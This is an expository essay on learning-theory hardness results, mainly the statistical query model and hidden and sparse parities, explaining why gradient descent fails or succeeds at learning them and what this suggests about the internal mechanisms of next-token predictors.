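# What hardness results in learning theory imply about the internal structure of next-token predictors

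## What does it mean for a function to be hard to learn?

A next-token predictor is a model trained to give a probability to each possible next symbol of a sequence, given the symbols before it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, start out as next-token predictors. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a procedure can infer from examples, and at what cost in data and computation. One of its products is the lower bound: a proof that any learner of a given kind needs at least so many samples, steps or queries. ("Learner" here means an algorithm.)

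Several lower bounds apply to gradient descent, the method that trains language models, so they may be evidence about how such models work internally. If training cannot produce a certain algorithm, then a model that performs well must work some other way, and we can conclude this without inspecting the model. How much we can infer depends on exactly what the bounds exclude, and "hard" has several meanings here that are easy to confuse.

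### Next-token prediction and its training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a whole text into a product of one-step predictions:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The model computes these factors, and their values depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

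The training penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/1024 gives ten bits, and 1 gives zero. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as an example. After "fox", the model should put most of its probability on "jumps", and the loss for the sentence is the sum of the losses for its nine words. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) points out that this objective is a long series of classification problems, and that the recipe has changed very little across the major models.

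Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) minimises the average loss, usually starting from random weights. At each step, it draws a small random batch of text, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the average loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the step size. SGD only makes small changes to the weights that appear to reduce the average loss slightly, and does not search through a list of candidate algorithms.

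### Learning a function from labelled examples

Most of learning theory concerns a simpler task than predicting text. The learner receives labelled examples (x, f(x)) of an unknown function f that takes n bits and returns one bit. The usual framework, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant's version supplied only positive examples, plus an oracle that answered the learner's questions. In the form now standard, the learner must work for every f in a fixed class of functions and every distribution over inputs. From independent examples, it must return a rule h that, with probability at least 1 − δ, disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The learner is efficient if the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

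Such a task can be posed as next-token prediction by writing out the n input bits and putting the label last. If the inputs are coin flips, no model can average less than one bit of loss on each of the first n tokens, so only the prediction of the label can improve. With n = 100, a model that guesses the label averages 101 bits of loss per sequence and one that computes f averages 100, so learning f reduces the loss by less than one percent.

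A next-token predictor gets feedback at every position, while a PAC learner gets it only at the end, but the extra feedback doesn't always make learning easier. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) studies a learner that sees strings from a language and, for every prefix, a list of the symbols that could legitimately follow. For some classes, these richer labels greatly reduce the number of examples needed. To learn a conjunction, which is a rule such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 4 is 0", a learner needs a number of examples proportional to the number of bits with ordinary labels, but only one example with the richer labels. For finite automata (machines that read a string while moving between finitely many states), the advantage can vanish. The paper shows this by padding each string with one extra bit, which makes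 all but one of the additional labels uninformative and leaves the problem as hard as before. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade had argued the opposite in an earlier workshop paper, and later found the error.

### Expressible, identifiable, findable

A model can fail to learn a function because no setting of its weights computes it, because the examples do not single it out, or because no efficient procedure can find it from the examples. The standard names for these failures are approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error (Abbe and Sandon, 2020, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*).

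A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, whether or not training finds that setting. If no setting does, more data will not help. A perceptron, for example, is a single unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. No choice of weights makes it compute "exactly one of these two bits is 1", but adding a hidden layer of units makes this possible. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have similar limits. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) lists several, including a proof that transformers cannot compute parity if they use "hardmax" attention, an all-or-nothing version of the mechanism by which they select earlier tokens.

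Identifiability is about whether the data determine f, regardless of the learner's computing power. Suppose f could be any function of three bits. There are eight inputs and so 2⁸ = 256 candidates. Three distinct examples reduce these to 32, and on each of the five unseen inputs, half of the remaining candidates give 0 and half give 1. Even a learner with unlimited computing power could only guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule for a finite class that contains the target: with probability at least 1 − δ, any member of the class that fits all N examples has error at most (ln |C| + ln(1/δ)) / N, where |C| is the number of functions in the class. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is proportional to n for a class of 2ⁿ functions, which is manageable, but proportional to 2ⁿ for the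 class of all functions on n bits, which is impractical unless n is small.

A function can be hard to learn even when it is expressible and the examples rule out every other candidate, because the learner still has to find it. The bound on error holds for any rule that fits the data, however the learner found it, but doesn't provide a way to find one. If the only available method is to try 2¹⁰⁰ candidates at a billion per second, the search takes about forty trillion years.

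### Hidden parity

Hidden parity is the standard example of a function that is expressible and identifiable but hard for some learners to find. The label is 1 if a fixed, secret subset of the n input positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number. There is one such function for each subset, so 2ⁿ in all.

Take n = 3 and the secret subset {1, 3}. The inputs 100, 110 and 011 each contain exactly one 1 at the secret positions, so all three have label 1. Going by the labels alone, the obvious guess is "always 1", which is wrong on half of the eight inputs. Linear algebra does better. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be unknown bits, with sᵢ = 1 if position i belongs to the secret subset. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2, the arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0:

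- 100 has label 1, so s₁ = 1.
- 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1, and therefore s₂ = 0.
- 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1, and therefore s₃ = 1.

Only the subset {1, 3} fits, so it is the secret. If the function could have been any function of three bits, the same three examples would have left 32 candidates. For larger n, the same method is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman) explains that it works because, if a new input is the sum modulo 2 of inputs already seen, its label is the sum modulo 2 of their labels. Here 010 is 100 plus 110, so its label must be 1 + 1 = 0, which agrees with the secret {1, 3}.

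In general, about n random examples are enough to identify a secret parity on n bits. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out any given wrong candidate with probability one half. After m examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is below 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. With n = 100 and 110 examples, that number is less than 0.001, and Gaussian elimination then finds the secret in on the order of a million elementary operations. Substantially fewer than n examples are not enough, because each label provides at most one bit of information and the secret has n bits.

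The function is also easy to express. Let t be the number of ones at positions 1 and 3. Then max(t, 0) − 2·max(t − 1, 0) equals 0, 1 and 0 for t = 0, 1 and 2, which is the parity. A ReLU, the most common kind of artificial neuron, computes each "max", so a network with two hidden units can compute the parity. For a secret subset of size k, one hidden layer of k + 1 such units is enough (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*).

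So a small network can express a hidden parity, a few examples are enough to identify it, and a standard algorithm can find it in well under a second. But a particular family of procedures, including ordinary gradient descent, fails to learn it. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) concludes that a transformer trained directly on inputs and labels should not be expected to learn it, because the problem is hard for learners that work from averages over the data. This difficulty can exist even without bad local minima. In the tree-shaped model that *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses, the parity of all n bits is expressible, and spurious local minima (points where every small change makes the loss worse although better weights exist elsewhere) do not block the way to it. Gradient descent still cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially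 many steps.

Neural networks can learn parities. Abbe and Sandon built a network with carefully designed starting weights on which SGD, fed one example at a time, emulates any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. The construction is deliberately contrived, and nobody trains networks from such a starting point, but it shows that the failure to learn parities depends on the combination of network, starting weights and update rule.

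Elimination, however, is sensitive to noise in the labels. Solving for a hundred unknowns involves sums of about 50 labels. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a sum of 50 is correct with probability only about 0.500007, by a formula that Blum and colleagues prove. The noisy version of the problem is believed to be hard for every efficient algorithm, which is a much stronger kind of difficulty than gradient descent failing on clean labels.

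### Why a bound concerns a class of functions

For the parity with secret subset {1, 3}, a programmer can set a network's weights to the two-unit solution before training begins, and gradient descent will then "learn" the function in zero steps. Abbe and Sandon make this point about any function that a network can express. So no theorem can show that every learner fails on one particular function of this kind.

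Lower bounds avoid the problem by requiring the designer to commit to a network, its starting weights and a training procedure before the secret is chosen from the class. A network preset to the parity on {1, 3} then does no better than random guessing when the secret is any other subset, because two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs.

Boix-Adserà's *Average-case statistical query algorithms* describes two ways to choose the secret. A worst-case bound guarantees only that each learner fails on some function in the class. An average-case bound covers a function drawn at random, so it is more informative about what will happen in an actual experiment. Abbe and Sandon prove an average-case bound for parities. When the gradients are averaged over large batches and carry some noise, a network of polynomial size trained for polynomially many steps cannot predict the labels of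 a randomly drawn parity noticeably better than chance.

Neither version settles whether one particular parity is hard to learn, such as the parity of all n bits, which networks also fail to learn in practice once n is moderately large. Shoshani and Shamir partly answered this by proving that, for every fixed parity on a large enough subset of the bits, gradient descent with added random noise makes essentially no progress unless the number of steps is exponential in the size of the subset. Their theorem specifies both the network (one hidden layer of ReLU units) and the starting weights (random, from a Gaussian distribution). It would be false if either could be chosen freely, because the solution could then be built in before training.

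### Conditional and unconditional bounds

Some lower bounds are proved unconditionally, while others hold only if a problem widely believed to be hard really is hard. Which kind a bound is depends on the restrictions it assumes on the learner.

The results on parity and gradient descent are unconditional. They apply to statistical query learners, which see only approximate averages over the data and not individual examples. A counting argument shows that each average can give information about only a few of the 2ⁿ candidate functions. This holds no matter how much computation the learner does between queries.

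Proving a bound is much harder when only the learner's running time is restricted. Checking whether a proposed small circuit fits a set of examples is easy, so if P equalled NP (if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), finding such a circuit would be easy too. Proving that no efficient learner exists for some class of small circuits would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem. Researchers usually rely on an assumption from cryptography instead, as Valiant already did. If an encryption scheme withstands an attacker who may choose inputs and see the results, then no efficient learner can recover the encryption function from examples, even though anyone who has the key can compute it easily. The result of Bhattamishra and colleagues on automata also depends on a cryptographic assumption, since an efficient learner would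 break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme.

This also explains why theorems about gradient descent have so many conditions on noise, batch size and starting weights. SGD in its general form can emulate every efficient learner, so an unconditional bound against it would be a bound against all efficient learning, which nobody has proved. Zhao also cautions that a bound on statistical query learners limits only what can be learned through such queries, so applying it to an actual training run requires a separate argument that the run could have been carried out using them alone.

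A hardness result can also depend on the form the learner's output must take. Pitt and Valiant showed that, unless RP = NP (a randomised relative of P = NP), no efficient algorithm learns an "or" of three "and"-statements if it must return a formula of that same form. Zhao compares this with an efficient algorithm that learns the same functions but returns a larger formula of a different form. A neural network doesn't have to return a formula, so Pitt and Valiant's theorem doesn't apply to it. The hardness results that matter for next-token predictors are those that let the learner output any efficiently computable rule.

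If a trained predictor labels hidden parities correctly at a size where a bound rules out learning by gradient descent, its training must have violated at least one of the theorem's conditions. The starting weights or the choice of target may have revealed the secret, or the training text may have spelled out intermediate steps. Or the model may never have stored a secret, and instead carries out something like elimination on solved examples in its input. These explanations imply very different mechanisms inside the model, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which one is correct.

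## Why does gradient descent fail to find a hidden parity?

Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity by combining labelled examples, but gradient descent only averages over them. If the secret subset could be any subset of a hundred bits, the gradient averaged over all inputs is almost the same whichever subset it is. The proof is short, but it may not cover real training runs, because the average over a batch differs slightly from the average over all inputs, and a suitably built network can exploit the difference.

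### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model, which Boix-Adserà describes as follows. The learner submits a query, which is a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label with values between −1 and 1. An oracle returns a number within τ, the tolerance, of the true average of φ. The oracle may return any number in that range, including the one least helpful to the learner. The learner can choose each new query based on earlier answers.

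A learner with real examples can answer its own queries by averaging φ over a sample. To answer q queries within tolerance τ, with failure probability δ, it needs on the order of log(q/δ)/τ² examples. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore requires roughly a million examples, and an exponentially small tolerance requires exponentially many.

In 1994, Avrim Blum and others showed that the number of queries needed to learn a class of functions depends on how many nearly uncorrelated functions it contains, a number called the SQ dimension. The correlation of two functions with values ±1 is the average of their product. In the version that Abbe and Sandon quote, the SQ dimension is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in absolute value.

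We can calculate the SQ dimension of parities by writing each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one. The parity on a subset S is then the product χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ over the positions i in S, which equals −1 when the number of ones in S is odd. When two parities χ_S and χ_T are multiplied, each position in both subsets contributes xᵢ² = 1, so the result is the parity on the positions that belong to exactly one of them. If S and T differ, there is at least one such position, and the product averages zero over uniformly random inputs. All 2ⁿ parities are therefore uncorrelated with each other, and their SQ dimension is 2ⁿ, the largest possible for functions of n bits.

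### How little of the secret reaches the gradient

There are 2ⁿ inputs and 2ⁿ mutually uncorrelated parities, so the parities form an orthonormal basis: every real function g on the inputs is a weighted sum of them, with weights E[g·χ_S]. (E stands for the average over inputs.) Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras's theorem in 2ⁿ dimensions, gives

Σ_S E[g·χ_S]² = E[g²]

The squared correlations between g and all the parities have a fixed sum, so g can correlate strongly with only a few of them.

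Now take a network with output f(x), train it on the labels y = χ_S(x) with the squared loss ½(f − y)², and look at the gradient for a single weight θ:

∂L/∂θ = E[f · ∂f/∂θ] − E[χ_S · ∂f/∂θ]

The first term is the same for every secret. Everything the gradient reveals about S is in the second term, which is the correlation of χ_S with the function ∂f/∂θ. Square it, average over the 2ⁿ equally likely secrets, and apply Parseval's identity with g = ∂f/∂θ:

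(1/2ⁿ) Σ_S E[χ_S · ∂f/∂θ]² = E[(∂f/∂θ)²] / 2ⁿ

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves the same result for any set of mutually uncorrelated target functions, with the number of functions in place of 2ⁿ. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture, so a deeper or wider network, or a transformer, has the same problem. The paper extends the result to classification losses by the same split into a term that doesn't depend on the secret and a term that correlates with it. For log loss, if f is the log-odds that the network gives to the label +1, the second term is half as large.

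With n = 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret (the signal) is typically 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, times the typical size of ∂f/∂θ. A gradient computed from b random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√b on the same scale. For a batch of a million, the error is about one thousandth, a trillion times the signal. The error shrinks to the size of the signal only when b reaches 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Spreading the examples over many small steps doesn't help much, because the accumulated signal grows in proportion to the number of steps and the accumulated noise in proportion to the square root of that number, so the total number of examples needed stays about the same.

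Finding part of the secret also doesn't improve the network's predictions. If the secret has 50 positions and the network has found 49 of them, the parity on those 49 is uncorrelated with the parity on all 50, so its predictions are right exactly half the time, the same as if it had found none. Training normally works by small improvements that each reduce the loss, and no such improvements are available here.

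Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran the experiment with randomly chosen parities and a network whose single hidden layer was ten times as wide as the input, which is wide enough to express every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as they added bits, and at around 30 bits it didn't improve on chance in any reasonable time. The formula gives a signal of 2⁻¹⁵ at that size, so a batch would need about a billion examples to reveal it. They attribute the failure to uninformative gradients, not to bad local minima or saddle points. They also report a similar theorem by Shamir for periodic functions of a weighted sum of real-valued inputs, so the problem isn't limited to bits.

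Abbe and Sandon turn the estimate into a theorem about a whole training run by comparing the run with one on labels chosen by coin flips. At each step the two gradients differ by a tiny amount, and random noise added to the weights hides the difference, so the two runs end with almost the same distribution of weights. A network trained on coin flips can't predict the parity, so the network trained on the real labels can't either. The theorem assumes full gradients, large enough n, a noise variance of at least 2^(−n/10), and a learning rate and gradient size of at most 2^(n/10). Under these conditions, fewer than 2^(n/10) steps leave the accuracy below 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). These exponents are much weaker than the estimate above. At n = 100, 2^(n/10) is only 1,024, so the theorem gives a strong bound only at several hundred bits.

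The same limit on total correlation applies to every SQ learner, whether or not it uses gradients. Since y is ±1, any query can be written as φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), where b takes values between −1 and 1. Its true average is E[a] + E[b·χ_S]. By Parseval's identity, the second term can exceed τ in absolute value for at most 1/τ² subsets S, and for all the others the oracle may return E[a]. That answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With n = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, each query rules out at most 10¹² of about 10³⁰ candidates, so the learner needs around 10¹⁸ queries.

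### Sparse parities

In a sparse parity, the secret subset has only k positions. There are "n choose k" such subsets, and their parities are still uncorrelated, so this number replaces 2ⁿ in the bound. The bound therefore depends strongly on k.

| Possible secrets | Number of candidates | Typical signal, at most | Examples needed to match the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 bits | 19,600 | 0.007 | about 20,000 |
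| any subset of 30 bits | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 0.00003 | about 10⁹ |
| 10 of 100 bits | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 10¹³ |
| any subset of 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10³⁰ |

The table's figures for sparse parities are optimistic because they assume that ∂f/∂θ consists entirely of parities on k positions. An ordinary network's derivatives also contain many other parities, so the signal is smaller.

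Abbe and Sandon conclude that noisy gradient descent with polynomial resources can learn a random parity of k out of n bits if and only if k stays bounded as n grows. For bounded k, they suggest in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) a network whose first layer already computes the product of every set of k bits, so that training only has to pick one. An SQ learner can do the equivalent by querying the average of y times each product, which is 1 for the secret subset and 0 for every other. The learner has many candidates to check but needs only a modest amount of data. For 3 bits out of 50, it makes 19,600 queries, and a little over a hundred examples are enough to answer all of them to within 1/2.

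### Is gradient descent really a statistical query learner?

The gradient of the average loss is an average over the data, so approximating it takes one statistical query per weight. But in an actual training run, unlike in the SQ model, the errors aren't adversarial and the gradients are averages over particular batches.

The first difference has caused mistakes. Shoshani and Shamir point out that the classical bound doesn't apply as it stands to ordinary gradient descent, whose gradients are either exact or randomly perturbed. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that an earlier theorem by Wies and others was stated for any gradient method with slightly inaccurate gradients but holds only for certain adversarial errors. Boix-Adserà shows that the lower bounds carry over in somewhat weaker form if training adds its own random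 noise, because Gaussian noise on each answer masks much smaller adversarial errors.

The second difference matters more. The sampling error comes from the particular examples in the batch, each of which carries one bit of information about the secret. The calculation for n = 100 treated this error as noise that hides the signal, but a learner that could recover the examples from it could find the secret by Gaussian elimination.

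Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the computer rounds it to a multiple of ρ. The outcome depends on ρ and on the batch size b:

- If ρ is below 1/(8b), then for anything an efficient learner can learn from examples, there is a network with suitable starting weights on which SGD learns it too.
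- If bρ² exceeds a constant times a logarithm of the number of weights and steps, SGD can learn nothing that an SQ learner cannot.
- Between these two ranges, the answer is unknown.

The first case requires a precision of 1/8,000, or 13 bits, for a batch of 1,000, and 23 bits for a batch of a million. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry 24 significant bits, which is enough for both. For the SQ range, Abbe and colleagues leave the constant unspecified. If it and the logarithm together came to 50, a batch of a million would be in that range only when the rounding was coarser than about 0.007, or seven bits. They say that practitioners often train with only a few bits of precision.

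The threshold comes from how the learner extracts an example. In a batch of size b, each example shifts the average of a yes-or-no quantity by exactly 1/b, so the learner can recover the exact count if rounding errors are smaller than half of that. Suppose it finds that 0.25 of the examples in a batch of four begin with 10. Exactly one example begins that way, so the fraction that begins with 101 is 0.25 if that example's third bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner measures the other bits and the label on the same batch to get the whole example. If two or more examples had matched, it would have lengthened the opening pattern by one bit and tried again with a new batch. On average, getting one complete example takes a number of batches proportional to n.

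None of this contradicts the gradient-variance proof, which is about the gradient averaged over all inputs. But it means that whether SGD is an SQ algorithm depends on the batch size, the precision and the network.

### A network built to store its examples

Extracting examples from gradients works only if the network's gradients measure the right quantities and the network can use the results. Abbe and Sandon's universal learner doesn't need to extract examples, because it trains on one at a time.

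Their network is a computer that uses SGD to write to its memory. Part of it is circuits that carry out ordinary computation, arranged so that training leaves their weights unchanged. Other weights serve as memory cells. When an example arrives, the circuits read it and the current memory, then compute which cells should change. They make the output depend on those cells so that the gradient step changes them by the intended amount. Once the memory holds enough examples, the circuits can run Gaussian elimination on them and use the result to label new inputs.

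A correct prediction produces no gradient, so the network can't store an example whose label it predicts correctly. It would then learn from a biased selection of examples. Abbe and Sandon solve this problem by supplying extra random bits with each input. Parities can be learned without this fix, because elimination works using only the examples with one of the two labels. The construction tolerates some noise in the weights, and that much noise is more than enough to make gradient descent on full averages fail. The starting weights also needn't be specific to parities, because one network can emulate a general procedure that learns anything learnable within a fixed polynomial budget.

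In Abbe and Sandon's construction, the initial weights already contained the learning algorithm, and SGD only ran it. Random initial weights have no circuits that control what is written to the weights or protect one part of the network while another changes. Nothing in them would make an update record an example in a form that later computation can use.

Some of their other results indicate how much of this machinery is necessary. If each weight has only a logarithmic number of bits and each step updates fewer than about n/log n of the weights, SGD needs exponentially many steps to learn parities. It also fails in the limit of small learning rates when the starting weights and each update contain enough random noise, provided that small changes to the weights don't alter the loss too sharply. They also cite a theorem by Ran Raz that learning parities requires either memory on the order of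 n² bits or exponentially many examples. For n = 100, that memory is on the order of 10,000 bits, about enough to write down a hundred examples. A modern network's weights can hold far more than this, but random starting weights lack a mechanism for using that space to store examples.

A large language model partway through training no longer has random weights, so theorems that assume a random start don't directly cover what it learns next. The gradient-variance bound does, because it holds for any weights chosen without knowledge of the secret. But it bounds the gradient averaged over the whole data distribution, so the same questions about batch size and precision apply.

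### Correlational queries and reused examples

Apart from a term that ignores the labels, the gradient of the squared loss contains only E[y·g(x)], the correlation of the label with some function of the input. Learning theorists call this a correlational query. When labels are ±1 and the distribution of inputs is known, correlational queries are as powerful as general statistical queries, because every query splits into a(x) + y·b(x), as above.

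With real-valued labels, the restriction can matter a lot. One example is the target y = χ_S(x)·(2 + x₇), where S is a large secret subset. This target is 2χ_S plus a second large parity whose subset differs from S only at position 7, so simple functions of x have no correlation with y. But y² = 5 + 4x₇, since χ_S² = 1. A learner that can query the average of y²·x₇ gets the answer 4 and learns from that one query that position 7 is special.

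Gradient descent can obtain such squares by using the same example twice. The first step moves the weights by an amount proportional to y. The second gradient on that example also has a factor of y, multiplied by a quantity that depends on the updated weights, so it includes a term in y². If the second step used a fresh example, the term would contain the product of two independent labels, and its average would involve only the two separate correlations. Lower bounds that assume correlational queries therefore need not apply to training that reuses examples.

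This gain disappears for hidden parities because y² is always 1. A fixed training set gives the learner another chance to pick out individual examples. Abbe and colleagues prove that full-batch gradient descent on m examples can again imitate any learner if the precision is finer than 1/(8m), though this also requires a specially built network. Kim and Suzuki prove a lower bound for gradients computed on a finite training set. Their bound assumes that the model processes each example separately, because a model that could compare examples could run Gaussian elimination.

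An ordinary network that reuses its examples tends to memorise them. In a small experiment, Abbe and Sandon generated images on a 13 × 13 grid, coloured each square black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images for up to 80 passes. It learned to label the training images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. A thousand examples are far more than needed to identify a parity on 169 bits, but the network learned one of the many other functions that fit the same images.

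### One particular parity

In that experiment, the label was the parity of all the squares, so the subset wasn't secret, and an average over 2ⁿ possible subsets can't explain the failure. The explanation has to involve the starting weights.

For most subsets, a symmetry argument is enough to prove hardness. If the starting weights are random and independent of one another, relabelling the input positions changes nothing, so every subset of a given size is equally hard to learn. When the secret has n/2 positions, there are exponentially many subsets of that size, and a bound that holds on average over them must hold for each one. Shoshani and Shamir credit Abbe and Boix-Adserà with a 2022 theorem of this type. The argument fails for the full parity because only one subset contains all n positions, so the average is over a single function.

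Shoshani and Shamir address this case by calculating what a single unit can detect. A ReLU unit with incoming weights w and bias b is active when w·x + b is positive. In their setting, where training maximises the correlation between output and label, the gradient for the bias is proportional to the average of χ_S(x) over the inputs, counting only those on which the unit is active. They prove that if w is drawn from a Gaussian distribution and b is zero, the mean square of this average is below 6·e^(−k/4) for a subset of k positions. At k = 100, the average's typical size is less than 0.00001.

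The proof rewrites the squared average as an average over pairs of inputs. The chance that a randomly oriented unit is active on both inputs depends only on the angle between them, so the proof can expand it in powers of the inputs' inner product. Powers lower than k can't involve all k secret positions, so they average to zero, and the remaining terms are exponentially small.

The weights may not stay Gaussian during training, and the gradient is large in some regions, such as where a unit's weights are 1 on the secret positions and 0 elsewhere. Shoshani and Shamir therefore add Gaussian noise at every step. Wherever the gradient is negligible, the weights then follow a random walk, which is extremely unlikely to reach one of these exceptional regions. As with Abbe and Sandon's theorem, the constants are far from what happens in practice. For a network of 1,000 units with 2,000 input bits,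 noise and starting weights of standard deviation 0.1, and a million steps, the theorem requires a subset of at least about 1,800 positions, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw training stall at 30 bits.

The small initial signal depends on the starting weights being Gaussian. If each of a unit's incoming weights is instead +α or −α with a random sign, the average for the full parity on 100 bits rises from below 0.00001 to about 0.04, which is half the probability that 100 coin flips give exactly 50 heads. Although most practitioners would consider this change minor, it makes the initial signal thousands of times larger. A larger first gradient doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. But Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that noisy gradient descent can learn parities slightly better than chance in a network with integer starting weights and an unusual, bump-shaped activation function.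 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time, can learn the full parity.

Shoshani and Shamir's theorem doesn't cover ordinary SGD, whose noise comes from the examples and depends on the current weights. It also doesn't cover the squared loss, except for a network with a single unit. They conjecture that learning parities is hard for an extremely broad class of architectures, but nobody has identified that class. The class would have to exclude the network that Abbe and Sandon built and the recurrent networks that learn the full parity.

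## Which functions do gradient-trained networks learn in practice?

The lower bound for sparse parity grows steeply with k, the number of secret positions, but at k = 2, 3 or 4 it still allows learning in a reasonable time. Ordinary networks learn such parities from inputs and labels alone, in a time not far above the bound.

### Sparse parity experiments

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on secrets of 2, 3 and 4 positions among 10, 20 and 30 bits, with fresh random examples at every step. Some networks had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units. Others had a single unit with a wave-shaped activation function, and others, which the researchers call PolyNets, multiplied k weighted sums of the input together. The researchers also trained a small transformer.

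With a suitable learning rate, nearly all of these networks reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. This held for batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three loss functions and three kinds of random starting weights. The transformer and the narrowest networks were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16 examples.

Training time grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the architecture, even though nothing in the starting weights favoured functions of only a few bits. The statistical-query bound also has k in the exponent, so gradient descent came close to the best that any statistical-query learner can do. But in further runs with more bits, the time grew faster than n^(αk), so the small cases can't simply be extrapolated to large ones. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift while the signal is still accumulating, which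 changes the signal.

### Progress before the loss falls

In most runs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The evidence suggests that the weights were not wandering randomly until they hit the solution, although that would produce a similar curve. Random search sometimes succeeds early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that shared starting weights but used different examples took similar times. If training were a random search, very wide networks would amount to many searches in parallel, but they were not correspondingly faster.

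A single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 shows what happens instead. Up to sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of χ_S(x)·xᵢ over the inputs that activate the unit, which are those with at least as many +1s as −1s. If i is a secret position, multiplying by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a parity on k − 1 positions. Otherwise, it adds i and gives a parity on k + 1 positions. Whether the unit is active is a majority vote of the bits, and majority correlates more strongly with small parities than with large ones.

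For n = 31 and k = 4, the exact formula for majority gives a gradient of about 0.0025 at the secret positions and 0.0003 at the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. A million examples reduce the sampling error to about 0.0007, which is small enough for the secret positions to begin to stand out.

With small batches, the gap accumulates over many steps. Every weight follows a random walk, but the secret weights also drift steadily, and this drift eventually exceeds the noise. The loss falls only once the secret weights are larger than the rest. Before then, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grows clearly differently than it does with random labels, which the paper's title calls "hidden progress."

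The error can fall suddenly even when training has no randomness. Barak and colleagues analyse a PolyNet in which each of the k sums covers its own block of bits, with one secret position per block. If all weights start at 1, the weight v on each secret position grows at the rate v^(k−1), and the other weights stay at 1. For k = 4, the solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/2. The weight takes 75% of that time to reach 2 and 99% to reach 10. In large blocks, v must become large before it outweighs the other weights combined, so the error stays near one half for almost the entire run.

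The theory for ordinary networks is less complete. Barak and colleagues' proof for a network with one hidden layer requires special starting weights and batches on the order of nᵏ examples, far more than the experiments needed. In wide networks with polynomial activation functions, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau.

Small fixed training sets add a further delay. Some networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to label new ones correctly, a pattern known as grokking. Sparse parity has since become a standard test for this effect. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses 3 secret positions among 40, and *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a modified update rule meant to shorten the delay, on cases as large as 2 secret positions among 400 and 4 among 50. However, *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) finds that training repeatedly on a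 smaller dataset can be faster than training on a larger one, and attributes the gain to sampling biases. Its test cases include 6 secret positions among 20.

### Staircases and leaps

A parity gives no credit for a partial answer, but other functions of the same bits do. Compare two targets, with bits written as ±1:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The targets x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ depend on the same three bits, and the learner doesn't know in advance which three. The terms of the second target are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, so a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 3 on that target. Learning x₁ reduces the error to 2, adding x₁x₂ reduces it to 1, and adding x₁x₂x₃ reduces it to 0. On the first target, the error stays at 1 until the network has found all three positions.

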